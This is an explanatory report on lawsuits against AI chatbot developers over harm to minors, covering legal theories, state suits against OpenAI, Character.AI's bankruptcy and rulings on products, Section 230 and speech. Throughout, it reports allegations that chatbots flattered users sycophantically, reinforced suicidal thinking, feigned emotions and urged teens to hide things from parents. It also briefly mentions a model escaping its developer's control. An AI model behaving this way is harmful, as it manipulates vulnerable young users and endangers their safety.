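# Youth-protection lawsuits as a way to constrain frontier AI developers

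## What are youth-protection lawsuits, and what could they force a company to do?

Youth-protection lawsuits are civil suits over harm that a company's product causes children and teenagers. In the United States, families, school districts and state attorneys general have brought them against tobacco, vaping and social media companies, and now against makers of AI chatbots. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under their consumer-protection laws (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play characters, faces similar claims.

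OpenAI is also a frontier developer, meaning that it trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as Anthropic, Google and Meta do. People worry about these models for reasons that have little to do with teenagers, such as the models' ability to break into computer systems. Lawsuits over harm to children might change how a company builds, tests and guards its most powerful systems. That depends largely on what each kind of plaintiff can ask a court for and what they must prove to get it.

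### Who can sue, and for what

A family that sues over its own loss and wins can recover compensatory damages, which cover costs such as medical bills and can extend to pain and suffering. A court may add punitive damages for especially egregious conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). If the child has died, relatives usually bring a wrongful-death claim for their own losses and a survival claim for harms the child could have sued over. One family whose teenage child died in April 2025 filed both, along with product-liability, negligence and unfair-competition claims, seven in all according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*.

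School districts sue over what the harm costs them, for instance in counsellors and staff time. They have relied mainly on claims of negligence and public nuisance.

A state attorney general sues on behalf of the public, usually under a state consumer-protection law against unfair or deceptive acts and practices (a UDAP law). Every state has authorized its attorney general to enforce one, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law-school course text. The attorney general can ask for civil penalties, disgorgement (the surrender of profits from unlawful conduct) and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Kentucky asked for all three when it sued Character.AI in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

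### What each claim requires

A hypothetical case shows how the claims differ. A company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers. Over several weeks, a 15-year-old girl tells it that she is starving herself, and it praises her discipline. She ends up in hospital. The praise is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

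To win a negligence claim, her parents must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough to justify liability, which typically means that the company could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Because the claim is about carelessness, the parents would ask how the company tested the chatbot before launch and what it did with complaints afterwards.

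Under product liability, whoever sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, however careful the seller was. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* pairs this test with another, under which a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The girl's parents would describe, as the alternative design, a chatbot that recognizes talk of starvation and stops the flattery. Their case would be much stronger if the company had already built such a chatbot and shelved it.

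A failure-to-warn claim works the same way, except that a reasonable warning takes the place of the alternative design. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates applies design-defect claims to an AI product's guardrails and style of interaction, failure-to-warn claims to its limitations and foreseeable misuse, and negligence claims to testing and monitoring.

These claims all depend on proving that the product injured a particular person, which is their weak point. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that many factors influence a suicide. The same is true of an eating disorder, and the defence will raise other causes in either case. Courts also have not settled on a general duty or defect theory for AI, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

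A state enforcing a consumer-protection statute often does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. Under the common law of fraud, a victim had to prove that the seller knowingly made a false statement with intent to defraud, and that the victim relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. According to Open Casebook, the attorney general does not have to prove intent or reliance under the statutes. Arizona, one of the eight states suing OpenAI, outlaws deception "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged" (Arizona Legislature, *44-1522. Unlawful practices*). Iowa, also among the eight, has nearly the same wording in the Iowa Legislature's *Section 714.16*. In the invented case, Arizona could sue without showing that the girl was misled or harmed, as long as it had the advertisement and some evidence, perhaps an internal test report, that the promise of safety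 was false.

Private plaintiffs lack this advantage. According to the legal commentary *Reliance*, Arizona courts require consumers who sue for damages to prove reliance, although the statute's text does not. In Arkansas, each consumer must individually prove a financial loss, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*.

The state also faces limits. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Violations; civil penalties*, Arizona can collect a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, but only if the violation was wilful. If the state accuses a company of hiding a fact, it must show that the company intended others to rely on the concealment. The conduct must also have some connection with a sale or an advertisement, which a company's private decisions may lack.

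Business groups still consider the rule too generous. The Institute for Legal Reform argues in *French Fries to Fossil Fuels* (2023) that officials now use these statutes to make policy. It proposes that legislatures require proof of specific consumer injury before a court can impose liability, which would remove much of the advantage a state's suit has over a family's.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as public health or safety. The remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to end or repair the nuisance by changing its conduct or paying for measures to address it. A school district would argue that the chatbot has worsened eating disorders across its student body and ask the company to pay for treatment and counselling. Plaintiffs other than the state generally have to show a "special injury", different in kind from what everyone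 else suffers.

| Claim | Usual plaintiff | Proof of injury to a particular person | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Family, school district | Necessary; a district proves its own loss | Damages |
| Design defect | Family | Necessary | Damages |
| Failure to warn | Family | Necessary | Damages |
| Consumer deception | State attorney general | Often unnecessary | Penalties, injunction, disgorgement |
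| Public nuisance | State, school district | Harm to the public; a district also shows special injury | Abatement |

### From complaint to settlement

If the girl's parents sue, their complaint will give their account of the facts and list their claims. A single complaint can include nearly every theory. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, Florida's complaint has four counts of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

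If many other families file in federal courts, a panel of judges can send the cases to one judge for pretrial work, which is called multidistrict litigation (MDL). A state's suit often proceeds separately in its own courts. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

The company responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every fact in the complaint is true. A chatbot's developer may say that it provides a service rather than a product, or that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. It may also invoke Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability as the publisher of content that others supply.

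Rulings at this stage are often mixed. In the multidistrict litigation over social media and adolescents, school districts brought nuisance claims under the laws of nineteen states. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let most of these claims proceed but dismissed those under the laws of Illinois, New Jersey, Rhode Island and South Carolina. The judge complained that both sides "flip-flop" on product liability. The companies had opposed its use elsewhere in the litigation, then cited it as the reason to dismiss the nuisance claims.

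A company that defeats every claim at this point keeps most of its files private. Otherwise, it must go through discovery, in which each side hands over relevant documents and answers questions under oath. This starts to put pressure on the company long before any verdict. The parents' lawyers would want the launch tests, the engineers' messages, and any experiment that compared a more flattering model with a less flattering one. Trial lawyers build AI product cases from internal emails, test results, and comparisons of what the company shipped with what was feasible, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). The public may see little of this before trial, because judges commonly issue protective orders that keep discovery material confidential.

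An attorney general can obtain documents before suing by issuing a civil investigative demand. Most litigants lack this power, and the state can use it without a judge's approval, as Open Casebook notes.

A judge cannot try a thousand similar cases one after another, so a few go to trial first. The verdicts in these test cases, called bellwether trials, don't bind the other families, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth and so affect the size of a settlement. Governments that sued over opioids based their bellwether cases on public nuisance claims and secured tens of billions of dollars in settlements, according to Policyholder Pulse, a blog on insurance law.

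The second pressure on the company is the cost of damages, penalties and years of legal defence. The third is the design mandate, an enforceable term about how the product must work. A judge can impose one by injunction, but more often the company agrees to one in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. Meta's August 2026 settlement with 52 states and territories combined $17 billion with changes to its apps, according to *3 things districts need to know* (Arundel, 2026).

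Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants the same combination from OpenAI. He said the company must pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program", as quoted in Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Florida's requests include orders barring the company from collecting minors' data without parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

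A state can sometimes act before harm occurs. Iowa's enforcement clause, which FindLaw reproduces, lets the attorney general seek an injunction against someone who "is about to engage in" an unlawful practice.

The three pressures can conflict. A settlement brings money and new terms quickly, but it also ends discovery, and documents that no jury has seen may stay sealed.

### Why plaintiffs lead with minors

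These legal theories also apply to adults, and the October suits accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults too. Plaintiffs emphasize minors partly because of juries. According to Chambers, the defence in AI product cases stresses unpredictability and the user's own choice, and plaintiffs reply that the company "didn't have to design it this way". Jurors are likely to give that reply more weight when the user was 15. But jurors' sympathy doesn't help every state as much as it helps families. In Iowa, the Supreme Court held unanimously that defendants in the attorney general's consumer-fraud suits have no right to a jury, Iowa Appeals reports.

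Bloomberg Government quotes a warning from the American Psychological Association that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a bot tells them. A company that knows this also has a harder time arguing that a teenager weighed the chatbot's advice and chose freely to follow it.

Contract law also helps the plaintiffs. Software disputes have traditionally depended on the terms that users accept, which may limit liability or send claims to private arbitration, but a minor can usually void a contract. Levy reports that OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The company may therefore argue that the family agreed to the terms, and the parties would then have to litigate whether a parent's permission binds the child.

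Child safety also draws support from both parties. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general wrote to technology companies to demand stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). But suing takes more commitment than signing a letter, and the coalition behind the AI suits is so far much narrower. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, seven of them Republicans, whereas 42 joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

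### Catastrophic-risk practices

A safer chatbot for teenagers is worth having, but it is a different thing from a safer frontier developer. Catastrophic-risk practices are what a developer does about dangers on the scale of mass harm, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that escapes its developer's control. They comprise:

- capability testing, which measures whether a model can do dangerous things, ideally before anyone outside the company can use it;
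- security, above all the protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft;
- containment, which keeps a model in training or under test away from outside systems;
- internal use, meaning what the company lets unreleased models do for its own staff, including research on the next model;
- decisions to release or halt, including who can stop a launch or a training run, and on what evidence.

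A lawsuit reaches one of these practices if it brings facts about the practice to people outside the company, or if an order, a settlement or the prospect of having to pay changes the practice. The invented case would reach none of them if its only result were that the company trained its chatbot to stop praising a girl who starves herself, because the company could do that without testing for weapons knowledge or improving the protection of its weights.

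There is still some overlap. A negligence claim concerns testing, and a deception claim can cover a company's public statements about safety in general. Florida's *Complaint* quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". The states' grievances also extend beyond children, as the title of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates.

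## Which AI developers have been sued over harm to minors?

Families and states have repeatedly sued two AI developers, Character.AI and OpenAI, over harm to minors. The suits against Character.AI began in 2024 and those against OpenAI in 2025. Google was a co-defendant in family cases against Character.AI. By early December 2026, Character.AI was bankrupt and at least eleven states had sued OpenAI. Three of the plaintiffs below also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

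| Filed | Plaintiff | Defendants | Court | Main relief sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia | Character.AI, its founders, Google | Federal court, Florida | Damages |
| August 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine | OpenAI, Altman | State court, San Francisco | Damages, changes to ChatGPT |
| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | State court, Kentucky | Penalties, disgorgement, injunction |
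| June 1, 2026 | Florida | Five OpenAI entities, Altman | Circuit court, Highlands County | Penalties, damages, disgorgement, injunction |
| October 14, 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia (separate suits) | OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Penalties, safeguards, profits from child users |
| October 23, 2026 | Texas | OpenAI entities, Altman | District court, Collin County | Penalties, injunction |
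| November 17, 2026 | Oregon | OpenAI | Circuit court, Multnomah County | $2.035 billion, stronger safeguards |

### Character.AI and Google

Some of Character.AI's characters are celebrities or children's cartoon figures, and others present themselves as therapists or doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had exploited him emotionally and sexually and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

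Garcia also sued Google, which did not run the app. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and in 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the company's technology. Garcia argued that Google had helped create the product. Google could also pay a far larger judgment than a start-up could.

In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward. Character.AI and Google settled with her and other families in January 2026, before any trial. That left open whether a jury would accept that a chatbot had caused a teenager's death.

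Several states, including Illinois, began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, and identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Kentucky filed its own suit in the month of the settlement. Bloomberg Government described Kentucky's complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws on consumer protection, privacy and children's online services. Most of the states that sued later in 2026 sued OpenAI.

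Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself under court supervision. The filing automatically pauses most private suits against the company. A state enforcing its consumer laws can usually continue its suit, but it generally has to wait with the other creditors for any money.

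Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and other users in any sale. Character.AI had restricted minors' access to some chatbot features without a court order, and the states warned that a buyer could reverse the restrictions.

The company also planned to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), an announcement from the Oregon Department of Justice. The buyer would not have had to delete a user's data on request. At least 42 states and the District of Columbia had already objected to a separate licence sale to Disney.

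The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company whose backers Character.AI tried to keep secret. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge approved the bid on the condition that Character.AI name the backers, who were Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business. Character.AI valued the bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a licence to some of its intellectual property. The judge has not yet approved either sale, and a hearing is set for December 7 and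 8.

Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Character.AI does not credit the states for this exclusion, but it announced it nine days after Oregon publicized its objection. If the states did cause the exclusion, they did so in a few weeks and without having to prove that the company had broken the law.

Money will be harder to get because the two bids total about $52 million, and the families who are still suing would have to share the proceeds with other creditors.

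### Families against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. In their suit, the seven-claim case mentioned earlier, they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking.

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that the chatbot had caused Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, including the rule on parental permission and the ban on using the service for self-harm. A jury may dislike the argument about terms because the user was a child in distress, but the argument about causation is more serious.

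In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, the Associated Press reported. By October 2026, the company faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* by Tech Policy Press. Many of these suits therefore concern harm to adults.

The cases about minors have been useful to the states. Iowa's petition cites two sets of parents, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). One set alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and the other that it gave their teenage son drug advice that led to his death. These are still allegations, but Iowa can offer them to a judge as concrete examples of the harm it alleges.

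### Florida's complaint

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It named five entities in the OpenAI group and described the role of each. According to the Florida Attorney General's complaint, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation sets the safety mission and publishes the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. One subsidiary runs ChatGPT's subscriptions, and another owns the underlying intellectual property. Naming all five makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that Florida sued the wrong entity, and it brings the part of the organization responsible for safety policy into the case.

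Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable as well. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and directed the product's design and safety policies. If the claim survives, his decisions and messages will become central evidence.

Florida's complaint against OpenAI covers much more than harm to minors. The state accuses the company of aiding mass shooters, encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves, embarrassing professionals who relied on false answers, and weakening users' critical thinking. It alleges that minors have become addicted to a product that feigns compassion and collects their data without their parents' oversight. It also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, although OpenAI's minimum age is 13.

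Among other features, Florida objects to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 and turned it on by default. OpenAI marketed memory as a way to make the chatbot more helpful, whereas Florida argues that it simulates a personal bond and leads people to use ChatGPT for longer. Memory could plausibly do both, so Florida's case would be stronger with internal research on how it affects teenagers.

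The deception claims depend on OpenAI's advertising. Florida points to posts that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and to advertisements that recommended it for health care, farming and running a family business. Florida says those advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. These claims need little evidence from inside the company, because the advertisements are public and Florida can test the product.

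Florida will also need such evidence to prove some of its accusations. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, its attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. But in the complaint, the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", the standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff expects to prove later.

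Much of the account of OpenAI's internal affairs in Florida's consumer-protection complaint comes from journalism. The complaint cites a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman and quotes private writings about abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which it takes from press coverage of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also wants the court to find that marketing and distributing ChatGPT there is a public nuisance, EPIC reports. Such a finding would let the court order abatement, which could require more than correcting a false advertisement.

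Florida prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI. According to the Florida Attorney General, they opened it after reviewing the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The gunman was an adult, so the investigation relates to the wider concern about violence.

### Ten more states

The attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their suits against OpenAI together at the Iowa Capitol on October 14. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho and Montana sued at the same time. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, compared the effort to the states' joint work on opioids. The eight states shared a strategy, but each filed in its own courts and has to win under its own statute. OpenAI therefore cannot end all the cases by persuading one judge.

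Iowa alleges that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings or restrict how minors use ChatGPT. According to Levy, it also alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona emphasizes secrecy, saying that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

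The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They also want OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works for young users and to give up its profits from children, according to 1430 KASI's *Eight States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

Texas sued nine days later under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, a state law meant to protect children online. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) describes allegations that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, lacked adequate age verification, and let the chatbot present itself as having human emotions to win users' trust.

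The orders that Texas wants are more intrusive than Florida's. According to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026), the state is asking the court to make OpenAI:

- bar minors from ChatGPT;
- obtain approval for new models from an expert whom the court appoints;
- stop the chatbot from giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence.

The expert could matter for catastrophic risk as well as child safety, because someone outside OpenAI would have power over the release of its models. Texas is a long way from getting this. It must first win or settle, and a judge may decide that requiring approval of every new model is too broad a remedy for misleading consumers. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was also in a close Senate race when he sued, which gave him a reason to make striking demands.

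Texas opens its petition with Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The remark may influence a jury's view of him, but neither of the state's two legal claims requires Texas to prove a danger on that scale.

Oregon followed with a suit against OpenAI on November 17. Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) places the case in Multnomah County Circuit Court. The state alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children and often failed to confirm that a parent had approved a minor's account. A state's deception claim does not depend on a specific incident, and Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that none in Oregon had led to the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

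Oregon also criticizes ChatGPT for Teens, a version that links a child's account to a parent's. State officials say its safeguards are easy to bypass and that it failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health. If Oregon can show those failures in court, OpenAI will have trouble using the new version as proof that it has fixed the problem.

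Rayfield is only the second Democrat among the eleven attorneys general, after Arizona's. Democratic attorneys general joined the much larger coalition in the Character.AI bankruptcy, so the imbalance probably reflects who was ready to sue OpenAI first more than which party cares about the issue. California's Democratic attorney general also sued OpenAI in November, but over how the company tests its models rather than over minors.

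Ten of the eleven state suits date from October or November 2026, so they are at a very early stage. Courts often take months to decide a motion to dismiss, and discovery and trial can take years.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says ChatGPT already has protections for children. Its version for teenagers has safeguards to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. The company also cites parental controls, break reminders, and outside experts who review its policies and the model's behaviour.

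OpenAI has published figures to show that teenagers mostly use ChatGPT sensibly. According to the company's statement in Levy, nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

These figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that ChatGPT is addictive for teenagers in general, but weak evidence against claims about the most vulnerable ones. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework and also discusses suicide with it would still count among the nine in ten. A small group could also use it for hours every night even if the average is 15 minutes. It would be more useful to know how many minors have long conversations about self-harm, and how often the safeguards fail in those conversations. The states can ask for both numbers in discovery.

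After the October suits, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also said the company wants to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". He repeated the point when Oregon sued. This argument has some merit, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, and a teenager could switch to a less careful chatbot. But it does not answer the charge of deception, because a company can describe its own product accurately without new rules.

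Altman has been less conciliatory, telling Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. Opsahl reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when she announced her suit and replied that "we refuse to accept that". The remark is awkward for a company that has advertised its product to parents as safe, although many technologies, including cars and medicines, involve such a trade-off.

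### Why other developers are less exposed

State officials have also raised concerns about companies other than OpenAI and Character.AI. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies about chatbots that had sexually inappropriate conversations with children. The recipients included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The next month, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children.

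None of the plaintiffs in the table sued Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. Google appears there because of its ties to Character.AI, not because of its own chatbot, Gemini.

Consumer reach explains part of the difference. ChatGPT has nearly half the American chatbot market, according to the states' October complaints. A product with more teenage users will be involved in more tragedies even if it is no more dangerous per user, and its owner can afford larger payments.

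Companion features also matter. Character.AI's product consisted entirely of characters that a lonely teenager might treat as friends or partners, and Florida makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT's memory and human-like manner. Meta could also be vulnerable, because the attorneys general said in their August 2025 letter that its internal documents had authorized its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", some as young as eight. Meta's large settlement with the states, however, came from litigation over its social media apps.

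xAI has faced a different kind of complaint, about sexually explicit material that people made with its chatbot, Grok, without the consent of those depicted. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action from the company. The material affects adults as well as minors, and the people harmed may never have used Grok.

Age policy is the factor a company can change most easily. OpenAI accepts users aged 13 and over, while Anthropic requires users of its consumer chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. An adults-only rule does not keep every child out, as Florida's allegation about users under 13 suggests. But a company with such a rule has little reason to advertise to parents, so a state has fewer promises of child safety to challenge. Texas is in effect asking a court to impose an adults-only rule on OpenAI.

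A developer's exposure to these suits therefore depends mostly on its consumer product and only loosely on how dangerous its most advanced models are. A developer that sold its models only to businesses could take the same catastrophic risks as OpenAI and give these plaintiffs almost no grounds to sue.

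## Can an AI developer be held legally liable for what a chatbot says to a minor?

An AI developer can probably be held liable on some claims, although the law is unsettled. In an early and detailed ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google go forward. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact.

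Conway was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and her order doesn't bind other courts, but other judges can borrow its reasoning.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A family can bring a strict product liability claim only against the maker or seller of a product. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that Character.AI was a service. The Restatement section that Florida follows gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have also long refused to treat ideas and words as products. When a mother blamed a video game for inspiring the player who stabbed her son, the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive ideas.

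Garcia replied that an app can be partly a service and partly a product. Conway found support in a Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which the plaintiff blamed a crash on an app that distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed.

Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some were about content, namely the characters' sexual conversations with Sewell Setzer and their remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. She ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design.

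However, the harm to Sewell allegedly came from words he read. Conway answered that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning is very broad, because almost anything a chatbot writes is possible only because of some design choice. A court that applied it literally would leave little of the rule about ideas. A more cautious judge might ask whether the defect would exist whatever the chatbot wrote. A missing age check would easily pass that test, but sycophancy would be harder to fit because nobody can identify flattery without reading the words.

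According to the Chambers guide, *Garcia* extended to chatbots the design analysis that courts had applied to social media. Developers still dispute applying it to chatbots. In three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In California, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

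Google made a different argument in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. It said a chatbot's outputs are too dynamic for product liability, Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. A chatbot writes something new each time, unlike a faulty water heater, which has the same fault every day. But the underlying model stays the same between updates, and engineers can measure its tendencies by running one prompt a thousand times. If it encouraged self-harm in 3% of those runs, that tendency could be a defect even though no one can predict the next reply.

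California courts may provide the next important answer. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, but according to Mondaq, the coordination order does not address the merits. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on December 1, 2026, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

A federal judge could reach a different conclusion from the state court. In another procedural ruling in April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

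Losing the argument about products would hurt families, but they could still sue for negligence, which does not require a product.

### Does Section 230 cover words the company's own model writes?

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for other people's content, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on other arguments, and Conway did not rule on Section 230 in the order.

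A developer's best argument is that its model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt. On this view, the chatbot rearranges other people's information, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a website.

If a chatbot praises a girl for starving herself, she has no outside author to sue, because no outsider wrote what she read. The developer trained the model and chose its instructions, which seems enough to make it responsible at least "in part" for the chatbot's words. This is the better reading of the statute, though a higher court could disagree.

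Whether immunity applies is less clear for some outputs. Character.AI's users can create characters by writing a name, a description and a definition, then share them. If a user wrote a character to be abusive, the company could argue that the abuse came from that user. Garcia alleged that even these characters rely primarily on the company's programming and training data. ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI would have a stronger claim to immunity if ChatGPT quoted a dangerous forum post word for word.

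Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 immunity by suing over a product's design. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). TikTok mostly shows videos that other people made. If TikTok can lose immunity over how it presents those videos, a company whose model writes its own text has a weaker claim to immunity.

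Invoking Section 230 also makes it harder for a developer to use the other main defence, that the chatbot's words are the company's own protected expression. To rely on the statute, the company has to attribute those words to someone else.

### Is the output protected speech?

Character.AI avoided that conflict by relying on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert this right on their behalf. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on sales to young men.

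The company then had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech. Conway replied that the Court protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, and that the defendants had not explained how a language model does the same.

Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about content moderation. If people write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. Barrett asked whether any human makes such a choice when a company lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the language model's decisions, and at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

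The judge left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, so Character.AI could have raised its free-speech defence again with better evidence. A court that accepted the defence would still have had to decide how much protection the speech deserved. The case settled before either question was resolved.

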